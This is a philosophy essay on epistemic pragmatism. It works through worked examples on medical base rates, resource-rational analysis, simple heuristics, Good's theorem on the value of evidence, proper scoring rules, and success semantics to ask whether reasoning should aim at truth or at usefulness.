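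The argument also works only when we judge reasoning by the reasoner's own values. Suppose a swindler is good at guessing which pensioners will hand over their savings. This reasoning is excellent by the swindler's values but dreadful by the pensioners'. If we judge it by the pensioners' values, as Stich's first condition allows, the swindler may have no reason to care what we conclude, though the pensioners and the police do. So Stich can explain why each evaluation matters to somebody, but not always why it should matter to the reasoner.

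### A medical test

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people take a test for a disease, and 10 of them have it. The test flags 9 of these 10, but it also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, so about 91% of positive results are false alarms.

One simple rule is to assume that a positive result means illness, and to treat everyone who has one. Another is to ignore a positive result, since the person is still probably healthy. The first rule leads to 89 needless treatments, and the second to 9 missed illnesses. The tenth ill person tests negative, so both rules miss that case and it drops out of the comparison. If N is the harm of a needless treatment and M is the harm of a missed illness, treating every positive is better when

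9M > 89N, or M > 9.9N.

So which way of reasoning is better depends on whether a missed illness is more than about ten times as bad as a needless treatment. Ana, who has young children, thinks it is 50 times as bad. Ben is a singer, and the treatment might damage his voice, so he thinks it is only five times as bad. The table shows the total harm for 1,000 people under Ana's values and under Ben's, counting a needless treatment as one unit.

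| | Treat every positive | Ignore a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's values | 89 | 450 |
| Ben's values | 89 | 45 |

Ana should use the first rule and Ben the second. They can agree on every fact, and neither has made a mistake about probability.

A third rule does at least as well for both of them. Under this rule, a person multiplies the chance of being ill by the harm of a missed illness, multiplies the chance of being healthy by the harm of a needless treatment, and accepts the treatment if the first figure is larger. For Ana the figures are 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 and 0.91 × 1 = 0.91, so she accepts. For Ben the first figure is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 and the second is again 0.91, so he refuses.

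This rule takes more effort and is easy to get wrong. Samuels and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Casscells and two colleagues gave a similar problem to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. In the problem, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it gives a false positive 5% of the time. Among 1,000 people tested, about one ill person and 50 healthy people will test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of illness. Only 18% of the participants gave an answer close to that, while 45% said 95%, ignoring how rare the disease is.

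If Ben made the same mistake with his own test, he would put his chance of being ill at 91%. He would then compare 0.91 × 5 = 4.55 with 0.09 and accept the treatment. He would have done more work than someone who ignores every positive result, but his rule would be worse for him.

Someone who judges reasoning by its truth can object that the example is about action, not reasoning. Ana and Ben should both believe that a positive result means a 9% chance of illness. They should act differently because they want different things, but neither has a reason to form beliefs differently. This is a good objection if both of them can work out the 9% and keep it in mind while they decide. Many people can't, or don't have time, so they act directly on rough beliefs such as "I'm probably ill" or "it's probably nothing". Which of these rough habits is better for someone depends on what they value, so the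 example supports the pragmatic account best when careful thinking is difficult or takes too long.

### What can we expect of limited minds?

Ethicists often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Samuels and colleagues apply this principle to reasoning. If we can't reason in a certain way, we have no duty to. A standard for human beings must therefore take account of our limited time, memory and attention, and the right standard for a great ape or a god might differ.

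The principle is a problem for the idea that we should always follow logic, which seems to require consistent beliefs. The textbook way to check for consistency is to write out every combination of true and false for a set of statements and look for one that makes all the beliefs true together. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n independent statements, so ten statements have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that even a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not get through the list for 138 statements in 20 billion years, and people have far more than 138 beliefs.

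Some methods are much faster than writing out the whole list. Computer programs can now check many sets of thousands of statements in seconds, because the statements have a helpful structure. But nobody has found a method that is fast for every set, and people don't run such programs in their heads. Samuels and colleagues cite similar results for the rule that a person's degrees of belief should together obey the laws of probability.

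Consistency can still matter. Samuels and colleagues point out that anyone can obey the conjunction rule in the Linda problem, so "ought implies can" doesn't excuse getting it wrong. But even if perfect consistency is an ideal, getting as close to it as we can isn't always an improvement. A person who spent every evening hunting for contradictions in old beliefs about geography would become a little more consistent, but would have no time to learn anything new or see friends. We have to decide how much checking is worthwhile by comparing what it achieves with what we give up to do it.

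The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had been arguing since the 1950s that theories of rational choice must take account of these limits. He proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning that they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. A woman selling her house may decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. To find the best offer, she would have to know about every buyer who might come along, but to satisfice she only has to compare each offer with her target. If weeks go by without an acceptable offer, she can lower the target.

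Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's abilities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Two research programmes have developed this idea. One focuses on the time and effort that thinking takes, and the other on how well simple rules fit the environments where people use them.

### Counting the cost of thinking

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that a good strategy makes the best use of a limited mind. They score a strategy, h, like this:

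score(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(time, mental resources)].

E is an average over the situations the person is likely to meet, and u(result) is the value of what the strategy achieves in each one. The best strategy is the highest-scoring one that the person's mind can carry out.

This is very close to Stich's calculation. His feasibility condition limits the set of strategies, and his list of outcomes could include the time and effort that thinking takes, since people who spend an hour on one problem can't spend it on something else they value. Lieder and Griffiths count that time and effort separately, which makes it easier to see when careful reasoning is worthwhile.

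For example, suppose a doctor considers a missed illness 20 times as bad as a needless treatment, and she sees the results of two tests. The first is the test Ana and Ben took, which gives 9 correct warnings for every 89 false alarms. The second is just as accurate, but only one person in 1,000 has the disease it detects, so every 1,000 people tested produce about 90 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct warnings. She should treat patients who test positive on the first test, because 9 × 20 is more than 89, but ignore positive results on the second, because 0.9 × 20 is less than 90.

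If 1,000 people take each test, treating every positive does 179 units of harm and ignoring every positive does 198. Weighing the chances and harms for each test does only 107, which is 72 units less than always treating. There are about 189 positive results, so weighing each one is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 72 ÷ 189, or about 0.38, of the harm of a needless treatment. A few minutes of arithmetic are surely less of a burden than that. The doctor can also do the arithmetic just once and write down "treat the first, ignore the second", which gives her a simple rule that works just as well.

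Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues used the same approach in 2018 to explain anchoring, the tendency to make estimates that are too close to an initial number. Samuels and colleagues describe the classic experiments, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. People had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the numbers in the opposite order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed the rest, adjusting upwards far too little.

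If each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer by less than the one before, it eventually becomes sensible to stop, even though the estimate is still too close to where it started. Five seconds isn't long enough to do the whole calculation, and Samuels and colleagues don't find the result very worrying. They are more disturbed by an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The median estimate was 45% for those who saw 65 and 25% for those who saw 10. The time and effort of thinking may explain why participants didn't adjust further, but it is less clear why starting from a number that obviously came from a wheel would be a sensible way to reason.

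### Deciding from a single sample

There is evidence that people often seem to decide after considering only one or a few samples from all the possibilities that what they know leaves open. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how many samples people should consider if each one takes time. They found that very few can be the best number over a long series of decisions, even though this looks like a poor way to use the available information.

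An example shows why. Suppose that you often have to choose between two routes home, and that each evening your evidence makes one of them 70% likely to be quicker. To take a mental sample is to imagine one way the journey might go. You imagine the likelier route being quicker 70% of the time and the other one 30% of the time. If you take one sample and follow it, your chance of choosing the quicker route is

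0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

If you take three samples and go with the majority, you choose the more likely route about 78% of the time, and your chance of being right rises to 61%. With unlimited samples, you would always choose the more likely route and be right 70% of the time, which is only 12 percentage points better than with a single sample.

The table shows the average number of correct decisions in 1,000 units of time, where one unit is the time it takes to draw a sample. Acting on each decision takes ten units in one column and a hundred in the other.

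| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Correct decisions if acting takes 10 units | Correct decisions if acting takes 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 63% | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 6.07 |
| 9 | 66% | 34.8 | 6.06 |

If acting is quick, one sample is best, because taking more leaves time for fewer decisions. If acting is slow, a few more samples add little to the total time, and seven is the best number. Even then, seven samples give only about 6% more correct decisions than one.

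The example assumes that there is always another decision waiting and that the only loss from a mistake is a missed success. Suppose instead that each wrong decision cancels out one right decision. When acting takes ten units, one sample then yields a net 14.5 successes in 1,000 units of time, three yield 17.5, five yield 18.0 and seven yield 17.6, so the best number of samples rises from one to five. The best amount of thinking therefore depends on what the person has to lose, as we would expect from Stich's account. The example does not justify a surgeon deciding from one sample.

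Critics of resource-rational analysis object that it is too flexible. Researchers can't directly observe how much effort a thought takes, and if they choose their estimates after seeing how people behave, they can make almost any mistake look like a sensible way to save effort. The best defence is to estimate the effort in one task and use those estimates to predict what people will do in another. Without such a test, a model may fit the data only because the modeller found suitable numbers.

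Another objection is that finding the best strategy for a limited mind can be harder than solving the original problem. For example, working out exactly how long to spend choosing lunch could take longer than choosing it. Researchers can reply that people don't need to do this calculation, because evolution and experience may have given them strategies close to the best. That is a fair reply if the aim is to explain behaviour, but to give advice, somebody still has to find out which strategy is better. A psychologist could do this once for thousands of people.

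For Stich, the values must also be the reasoner's own. In experiments, the researcher usually sets them by awarding points or small sums of money, so participants may reason very efficiently to earn points they don't care about. To evaluate their reasoning pragmatically, we would have to replace the points with what they themselves value.

### Simple rules in the right surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study what they call ecological rationality. They think a rule works well in some surroundings and badly in others, rather than being rational or irrational in general. They have concentrated on "fast and frugal" rules, which need little information and hardly any calculation.

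One of these rules is take-the-best. Suppose you have to say whether Bonn or Heidelberg has more people. You think of the clue that most reliably indicates a large city, such as being a national capital, and check whether it applies to only one of the two. Bonn was the capital of West Germany, so you answer Bonn and stop. If neither city had been a capital, you would have tried the next most reliable clue.

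In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue its own weight. On the data used to set up the methods, regression gave 77% correct answers and take-the-best 75%. On new cases from the same sources, take-the-best gave 71% and regression 68%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average, while regression used all the available clues, an average of 7.7. With few cases to learn from, regression adjusts its weights to fit chance patterns in the data, which don't recur in new cases.

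A rule that takes years to learn would be of little use to most people, however good it is. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied how quickly people or machines could learn three kinds of rules from experience: rules that rely on a single clue, rules that consider clues one at a time in a fixed order, and rules that simply count the clues on each side. They found that learners can make substantial progress with only a few examples.

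These results matter to a pragmatist because they show that a feasible rule isn't always a poor substitute for an ideal one. Paula Parpart and colleagues qualified them in 2018, showing that rules such as take-the-best are extreme versions of regression and that intermediate versions usually predicted best. So it often helps to give some information less weight, but seldom to ignore it completely. People may still do well to use the extreme versions because they are much easier.

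It is also unclear which surroundings to use for the test. Samuels and colleagues list possibilities including the environments in which our ancestors evolved, psychologists' laboratories, and modern societies with or without schooling. The same rule may do well in some of these and badly in others. Stich can answer this more easily than most, because he chooses the surroundings according to the purpose of the question. For example, someone who wants to improve how people read medical test results should test rules on such results. But a person may not know what kind of surroundings they are in, and until they do, a theory of which rule suits which surroundings is of little help.

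The larger gap, for a pragmatist, is that this research often scores rules by how many answers they get right. In the medical example, 98 people test positive. Someone who always assumes a false alarm is right in 89 of those cases, and someone who always assumes illness is right in 9. By this measure, the first rule is better for both Ana and Ben, though Ana would think it five times as harmful as the second.

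Some of the work on simple rules does take the stakes into account. In 1997 the doctors Lee Green and David Mehr described a short list of yes-or-no questions for deciding which patients with chest pain should go to a coronary care unit. At each question, one answer decides where the patient goes and the other leads to the next question. If a worrying answer to the first question is enough to send a patient to the unit, doctors will miss fewer heart attacks but fill more beds with people who don't need them. If a reassuring answer is enough to keep a patient out, the opposite happens. Whoever designs the list has to decide how many unnecessary admissions to accept to avoid missing one heart attack, and they can't work that out from how often each version is right.

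## Do people need true beliefs to get what they want?

Stich holds that the best way to reason is the one most likely to get people what they value. Several critics reply that people can't get what they want without true beliefs about how to get it, so judging reasoning by its usefulness still means judging it by whether it produces true beliefs. If the critics are right, everyone who values anything has a reason to want true beliefs, even if they don't care about truth for its own sake.

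### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith makes the argument with an example about buying a toaster. To choose between two toasters by Stich's method, a shopper has to work out the consequences of buying each one, decide how much she values those consequences, and do some arithmetic. The method leads her to the better toaster only if she has true beliefs about the toasters (or at least accurate probabilities) and about her own values, and does the arithmetic correctly.

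Kornblith argues that if she cares only about happiness and has a mind that is good at producing it, she will believe whatever she would be happiest to believe about the toasters, her own values and which purchase would serve her best. She may well buy the wrong toaster and end up less happy. She also could not easily discover that she had been wrong to adopt this kind of mind, because she would have to use the same mind to find out.

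Kornblith concludes that we should judge ways of reasoning mainly by how well they lead to truth. He thinks this advice applies to everyone, since everyone values something. He allows that other qualities, such as speed, may also matter.

Kornblith openly assumes that most of a useful mind's beliefs would not be true, and the argument depends on this assumption. He thinks it is fair to Stich, because Stich's view would be uninteresting if useful minds and accurate minds had much the same beliefs. But Stich doesn't need them to differ that much. A useful mind could have true beliefs about toasters, trains and medicines, and a few flattering false ones about its owner's singing. Stich would still disagree with Kornblith about why the true beliefs are good and whether anything is wrong with the false ones.

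Kornblith also confuses a mind that makes its owner happy with one that believes whatever is pleasant. Suppose pleasant beliefs about a new toaster give the shopper 2 units of happiness, and burnt toast every morning will reduce her happiness by 10. Stich's calculation includes the burnt toast, so it puts the mind with pleasant beliefs 8 units below one that would have led her to a toaster that works. The example is therefore not a counterexample to epistemic pragmatism, and it gives good reason to expect that pragmatists will usually recommend fairly accurate minds.

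The argument has a larger gap. Stich would ask why the shopper needs true beliefs rather than TRUE* ones, which count as correct under some other way of pairing brain states with conditions in the world. Kornblith admits in a note that he cannot address this question adequately. He says only that people who weigh costs and benefits have traditionally assumed that they need truths.

### Comparing truth with a rival

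Loewer compares the two directly. His numbers would fit a farmer choosing between two crops before a summer that is 60% likely to be wet. The table shows what each crop is worth to her.

| | Wet summer (60%) | Dry summer (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| First crop | 10 | 0 |
| Second crop | 0 | 8 |

If she learns nothing more, she should plant the first crop, which has an expected value of 6. If she will learn the truth before planting, she can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the truth is worth 3.2 to her. Under a rival to truth, the belief that the summer will be wet is TRUE* exactly when the summer will be dry. With TRUE* beliefs she plants the wrong crop every time and gets nothing, 6 less than she could expect if she had learned nothing.

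Most rivals to truth agree with it some of the time. If the farmer's TRUE* belief is also true nine times out of ten, whatever the weather, she can expect 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28, which is much better than learning nothing but still worse than learning the truth. If the two coincide less than about 65% of the time, she would do better to ignore her TRUE* beliefs and plant the first crop. These rivals help her only because they overlap with truth. A rival can do better than truth only if we build it from knowledge of how things will turn out, as in the case of Harry's flight.

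Loewer has to add the strange assumption that the farmer forgets which kind of belief she chose to have. Otherwise she could correct for it by planting for a dry summer whenever she believed the summer would be wet. A genie could give people TRUE* beliefs, but nobody can knowingly aim at beliefs that differ from the truth, because anyone who thinks that the summer will be wet also thinks it is true that the summer will be wet.

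Loewer also separates two ways of measuring what a belief is worth, by the person's own probabilities and by the real chances. Someone who thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads is reasonable to bet on heads, even if the real chance is 30% and tails is the better bet. When the farmer learns exactly what the summer will be like, she does at least as well as she would have without knowing, on either measure, because she always plants the right crop. When people learn only part of what matters, as Harry does, learning the truth is certain to help only when measured by their own probabilities. But Loewer remarks that our ancestors would not have survived if they had often been in Harry's position.

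### Good's theorem

Loewer's calculations apply a general result about evidence. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. One person might know only that a champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, while another knows this and much else about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, each can work out a probability that is correct given what they know, so it is hard to explain why anyone would rather bet using the second person's probability. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer by proving that people who maximise expected value never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose, and often expect to gain.

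*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a closely related argument in 1931.

Suppose that an act is equally likely to pay +10 or −10, and that you can decline it. Its expected value is 0, so you have no reason either to accept or to decline. Then someone offers you a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the act is worth

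0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6,

so you accept. After an unfavourable result it is worth −6, so you decline and get 0. Each result is equally likely, so the chance to take the test first raises your expected value from 0 to 3. A perfect test would raise it to 5.

The proof generalises this. Before the test, the favourable result contributes half of 6 to the value of accepting, or +3, and the unfavourable result contributes −3. If you decide without looking, you have to take both or neither, and you get 0 either way. If you look, you can take the +3 and leave the −3. In general,

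sum over results of (value of the best act for each result) ≥ value of the best single act over all results.

The left side can't be smaller, because a person who looks is still free to do what they would have done anyway.

A test gains a person nothing if no result would change their decision. Suppose that an act pays +10 or −2, and that its expected value without the test is 4. After an unfavourable result, its expected value is still 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so the person would act whatever the test showed.

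Ayer had asked about evidence people already have, but the theorem is about whether to gather more. Good replied that consulting what we already know is a kind of observation, and usually takes no effort. In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, Schurz (2024) builds on the same proof to defend the rule that our degrees of belief should take account of all our evidence.

### When it is better not to look

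Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to accept. The evidence must be free, since nobody should pay more than 3 for the test in the example. Looking must not change the thing in question, the way opening the oven may ruin a soufflé. People must also expect to respond to the evidence properly. In Good's proof, this means that they conditionalise, so their new probability for a claim is the one they previously gave it on the supposition that this evidence would turn up. They then choose the act with the highest expected value.

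Graves's 1989 paper *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extended the proof to people whose evidence is uncertain, such as someone who glimpses a colour in poor light. But Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem still rests on two assumptions that are far from obvious.

Their first example is a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a quick look lets you place it only to within one position on either side. Two tickets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before you look, each ticket is worth 50 cents to you, so you buy neither. If the hand is at 53, then after looking you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the "even" ticket now seems to be worth about 67 cents. You buy it and lose your money, because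 53 is odd. You can work out in advance that the same thing will happen wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look.

One could reply that someone who sees that the hand is between 52 and 54 can infer that it is at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that people may not be able to tell which range they have seen. It is controversial whether eyesight works like this, but they claim only that a supposedly obvious principle shouldn't depend on the answer.

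Their replacement for Good's advice is to make your actions depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. A computer that detected the hand's position could buy the right ticket for you, even if you never learned where the hand was pointing. So people benefit from a match between what they do and how things are, which doesn't strictly require them to have true beliefs. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm even if its owner doesn't know the temperature. Still, people have no such device for most of the choices they face, and someone needed many true beliefs to build the first thermostat.

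The second example, the Allais paradox, is about risk. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected value can have both preferences.

To see how it affects the theorem, suppose that a lottery with 100 numbered tickets settles both choices. In each choice, the two options differ only if the winning number is 11 or lower, and in that case both choices are between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone who learns for free that the number is 11 or lower must therefore treat the two choices alike. The option they would then take conflicts with their current preference in one of the two choices, so in that choice they would rather not find out whether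 the number is 11 or lower.

Defenders of expected value reply that such preferences are irrational, and that a clever bookmaker could charge these people to withhold information from them. Ahmed and Salow don't take sides. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that, on plausible theories of choice, the theorem also fails for people whose degrees of belief are too vague to express as exact numbers.

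These exceptions matter to a pragmatist, who can't dismiss a dislike of risk just because it is inconvenient for a theorem. But the person in the lottery example is only avoiding a fact that would lead them to a choice they now reject. The example gives no reason to think they would be better off with a false belief about the winning number.

### Deriving accuracy from betting

Most beliefs come in degrees, so we need a way to score them to compare their accuracy with their usefulness. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) derives such scores from the practical losses that inaccuracy causes, using a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989.

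Suppose you think rain tomorrow is 70% likely. Someone will offer you a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything between nothing and £1. You will buy it if it costs less than 70p. We can compare your results with those of someone who knows whether it will rain.

If it rains, that person buys at any price, while you miss the tickets that cost more than 70p. The price has a 30% chance of being that high, and you then miss an average profit of 15p, so you lose 4.5p on average. If it stays dry, that person buys nothing, but you have a 70% chance of buying a ticket, at an average price of 35p, so you lose 24.5p on average.

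The same reasoning works for any degree of belief, or credence, c. If q is the price,

average loss if the claim is true = ∫ (1 − q) dq, from c to 1, = (1 − c)²/2

average loss if the claim is false = ∫ q dq, from 0 to c, = c²/2.

When prices are evenly spread, the amount a person loses on average for not knowing the answer is exactly half their Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the person's credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

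The score has another useful property. If your real credence is p, you expect the loss from acting on a credence of c to be

p(1 − c)²/2 + (1 − p)c²/2,

which is smallest when c = p. If you think rain is 70% likely, you expect to lose 10.5p by acting on that figure, but 12.5p by acting as if it were 50% or 90%. Scores on which people always expect their own credences to do best are called strictly proper.

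Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake need strictly proper scores for their main arguments, but find it hard to say what is wrong with other scores. The simplest alternative is to add up the gaps between credences and the truth without squaring them. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Ana gives each colour a credence of 1/3, and Ben gives each a credence of 0. Whichever ball comes out, Ana's gaps add up to 4/3 and Ben's to only 1, so by this measure Ben is more accurate, though he is certain that no colour will be drawn. Betting shows what is wrong with that verdict. If each is offered a £1 ticket on every colour, at prices spread evenly between £0 and £1, Ana makes on average 33p less in total than someone who knows the result, and Ben makes 50p less.

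Prices in real life are not evenly spread, and some bets matter more than others. Levinstein therefore gives each price a weight, m(q), which combines how likely a person is to face a bet at that price with how much is at stake. The losses become

loss if true = ∫ (1 − q)m(q) dq, from c to 1

loss if false = ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to c.

Different weights lead to different scores, including the three that philosophers use most. The table shows the loss when the claim is true.

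| Where most of the weight is | m(q) | Loss if true | Name of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1 | (1 − c)²/2 | Brier (halved) |
| Near 0 and 1 | 1 ÷ [q(1 − q)] | −ln c | Logarithmic |
| Near ½ | 1 ÷ (2q² − 2q + 1)^(3/2) | 1 − c ÷ √(c² + (1 − c)²) | Spherical |

Levinstein suggests that a score like the logarithmic one suits the question of whether your house will burn down, up to a point. How much you should pay for insurance depends heavily on whether you think the chance is 1% or 0.01%, but one in a million and one in ten million are both small enough to ignore. The spherical score suits rain better, because whether to cancel a picnic depends on whether rain is more likely than not. Claims that will probably never affect a decision, such as whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand, get almost no weight.

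Schervish's theorem shows that every such weighting leads to a proper score, and that the score is strictly proper if hardly any prices have zero weight. That condition matters because a forecast may affect only one decision. If that decision is whether to take an umbrella, and you take one whenever rain is more than 40% likely, then forecasts of 41% and 99% lead to the same result. Finer accuracy is useful only if people might face many different decisions, or don't yet know which ones they will face.

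The choice of score can also affect which evidence to look for. Levinstein imagines a fan who gives her team a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or take a 20% chance of learning the result and an 80% chance of learning nothing. By the Brier score she should find out who is pitching, since her expected inaccuracy is then 0.1875 rather than 0.2. By the logarithmic score she should take the other option, since her expected inaccuracy is then about 0.55 rather than 0.56. But some evidence is better on every score. A well-conducted poll of 5,000 voters is better than one of 50, whatever someone plans to do with the result.

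This means Kornblith is right that people who want anything have a practical reason to want accurate beliefs about whatever their choices may depend on. But Stich can point out that there are many versions of accuracy, and that people's values and circumstances determine which one they should want. Levinstein leaves open whether accuracy might also be valuable for its own sake, but the derivation doesn't require it to be.

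### Does success determine what is true?

For all these results, we took for granted what people's beliefs are about. A ticket on rain pays if it rains, and we assumed the buyer's credence was a credence in rain. Stich's question about TRUTH* comes up again, because another interpretation function could pair the same brain state with something else. According to success semantics, there is a reason to prefer some of these functions to others.

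The idea of explaining true belief in terms of useful behaviour comes from Ramsey, who in 1927 considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we can therefore call the behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, and call the belief true when the behaviour is useful. In 1990 J. T. Whyte turned this into a general theory, in which a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it leads to satisfy the person's desires.

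If this is right, truth has an advantage over many of its rivals, such as the function that swaps cats and dogs. When the pet owner puts out fish to feed the animal at the door, she succeeds only if it is a cat, so that function gets her belief wrong. Truth would then be useful for a reason, and not just because we happen to have inherited a particular function.

Stich's own rival, which counts both H₂O and XYZ as water, is harder to exclude. A thirsty person who believes there is water in a glass will quench their thirst with either liquid. If that is all the belief ever leads to, success semantics favours the rival. A chemist who wants to make hydrogen from the liquid may succeed only with H₂O, so the theory may assign the chemist's belief a narrower condition. A person's successes therefore don't always select our ordinary function, but where two functions fit all of them equally well,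 the person loses nothing by having beliefs that are true on one rather than the other.

Critics have found problems with the theory itself. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) discusses one problem using the example of someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the cupboard. The action might fail because a different belief is false, such as a belief about where the cupboard is. Defenders reply that the same belief also contributes to many other actions, and that we can work out its truth condition by comparing them all, much as we solve simultaneous equations.

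The action might also fail even if all the person's beliefs are true, because the cupboard is locked and they have never thought about locks. Whyte answered that people who act also believe nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that people often try things without being sure they will work. If we define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes empty. Nanay therefore limits the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide movement, such as those involved in reaching for a cup.

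González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks that Nanay is too quick to call the theory empty, but that it fails anyway because of obstacles. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling, and uses it to cook pasta, will fail if the pasta is rotten. We can show that the state of the pasta isn't part of the belief's truth condition by looking at another action based on the same belief, such as using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Very salty water would spoil the thermometer setting but not the pasta. Yet very low air pressure would spoil both, and so would somebody knocking the pot over. However many actions we compare, they may all depend on some further condition that has nothing to do with what the person believes.

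In the philosopher Simon Blackburn's version, a belief is about whatever explains the success of the actions it leads to, when they succeed other than by luck. This avoids the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. González de Prado Salas replies that normal air pressure also helps to explain why someone succeeds in cooking pasta, and that what counts as the explanation depends on who is asking.

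This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define exactly what every belief means, but it helps Stich much less. To defend TRUTH*, he needs functions that differ from ours to be just as good, and the leftover conditions in these examples don't make them so. A function on which the belief about the pot is true only if the water is boiling and the air pressure is normal is a little stricter than ours, but very different from one on which the belief is about dogs.

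Success semantics also rests on the assumption that we know what people want. If someone reinterprets the pet owner's desires along with her beliefs, putting out fish for a dog might count as success. But Stich's own standard rests on the same assumption.

The link between truth and success is tightest for beliefs about what an action will lead to. Mellor and Bradley, in *Conditionals*, argue that whether people act depends on whether they believe that acting will get them what they want and that not acting won't. The action succeeds if and only if those beliefs are true. But those beliefs can rest on false ones. González de Prado Salas describes someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but whose watch is an hour fast, and so catches it. The two errors cancel out, making the belief "if I leave now, I will catch my train" true. If this person corrects only the watch, they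 will miss the train next time.

### Effects that don't come from choices

Kornblith, Loewer, Good and Levinstein all count only the effects that beliefs have through people's choices. Levinstein explicitly sets aside the pleasure of being confident that your colleagues are fond of you, and cases in which a belief changes the chance of the event it is about. Good's theorem has the same restriction, because it doesn't apply to evidence that is painful to have. In the earlier example, the test was worth 3. If an unfavourable result also caused distress equal to a loss of 8, the distress would lower the test's value by 4 on average, since half the results are unfavourable. A person with those values would do better to decide without the test.

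## Where do accuracy and usefulness come apart in practice?

Beliefs can benefit people in ways unrelated to choosing well, as the case of the distressing test result shows. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In 1991 William Lycan thought natural selection could hardly do better than to give us methods that tend to lead to truth. Stich suspected that our minds are more flexible than Lycan thought and much less likely to produce true beliefs. But Stich agreed that this was "a brutely empirical question" and that neither of them had much evidence.

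There is now more evidence that false beliefs can be useful, but much of it shares a weakness. It shows that an animal or a person does well with a false belief, but not that the false belief was necessary. The benefit may have come from a cautious or bold action that someone with accurate beliefs could also have taken.

### Better safe than sorry

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had hinted that natural selection will favour ways of thinking that usually yield true beliefs, because animals with true beliefs cope better. In 1985 Stich replied by citing experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had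 eaten in, or food pellets of a particular size.

If the rats believed that the food had made them ill, they were wrong. Stich guessed, without figures, that most illnesses in wild rats come from infections unrelated to distinctive food, so most such beliefs would be false in the wild too. He argued that a biologist wouldn't be puzzled if this were true, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but may die if it eats a poisonous one.

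Suppose a forager comes across 1,000 unfamiliar plants, 100 of them poisonous. Eating a harmless plant gains the forager 1 unit of benefit, and eating a poisonous one loses 150. One method of judging plants correctly classifies 95% of the harmless plants and 95% of the poisonous ones. A more cautious method identifies every poisonous plant but misclassifies 600 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Method | Correct judgements | Harmless plants eaten | Poisonous plants eaten | Total value |
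|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 950 | 855 | 5 | 105 |
| Cautious | 400 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The cautious forager is wrong about most of the plants but does almost three times as well. If we judged the two methods by the proportion of true beliefs they produce, we would recommend the one that is worse for survival.

But the cautious forager could do just as well without its false beliefs. It refuses 700 plants, of which 100 are poisonous. Another forager could refuse the same 700 while believing, correctly, that each has a one in seven chance of being poisonous, because with these values a plant is worth eating only if that chance is below 1 in 151. This forager also ends up with 300 units, without making any mistakes.

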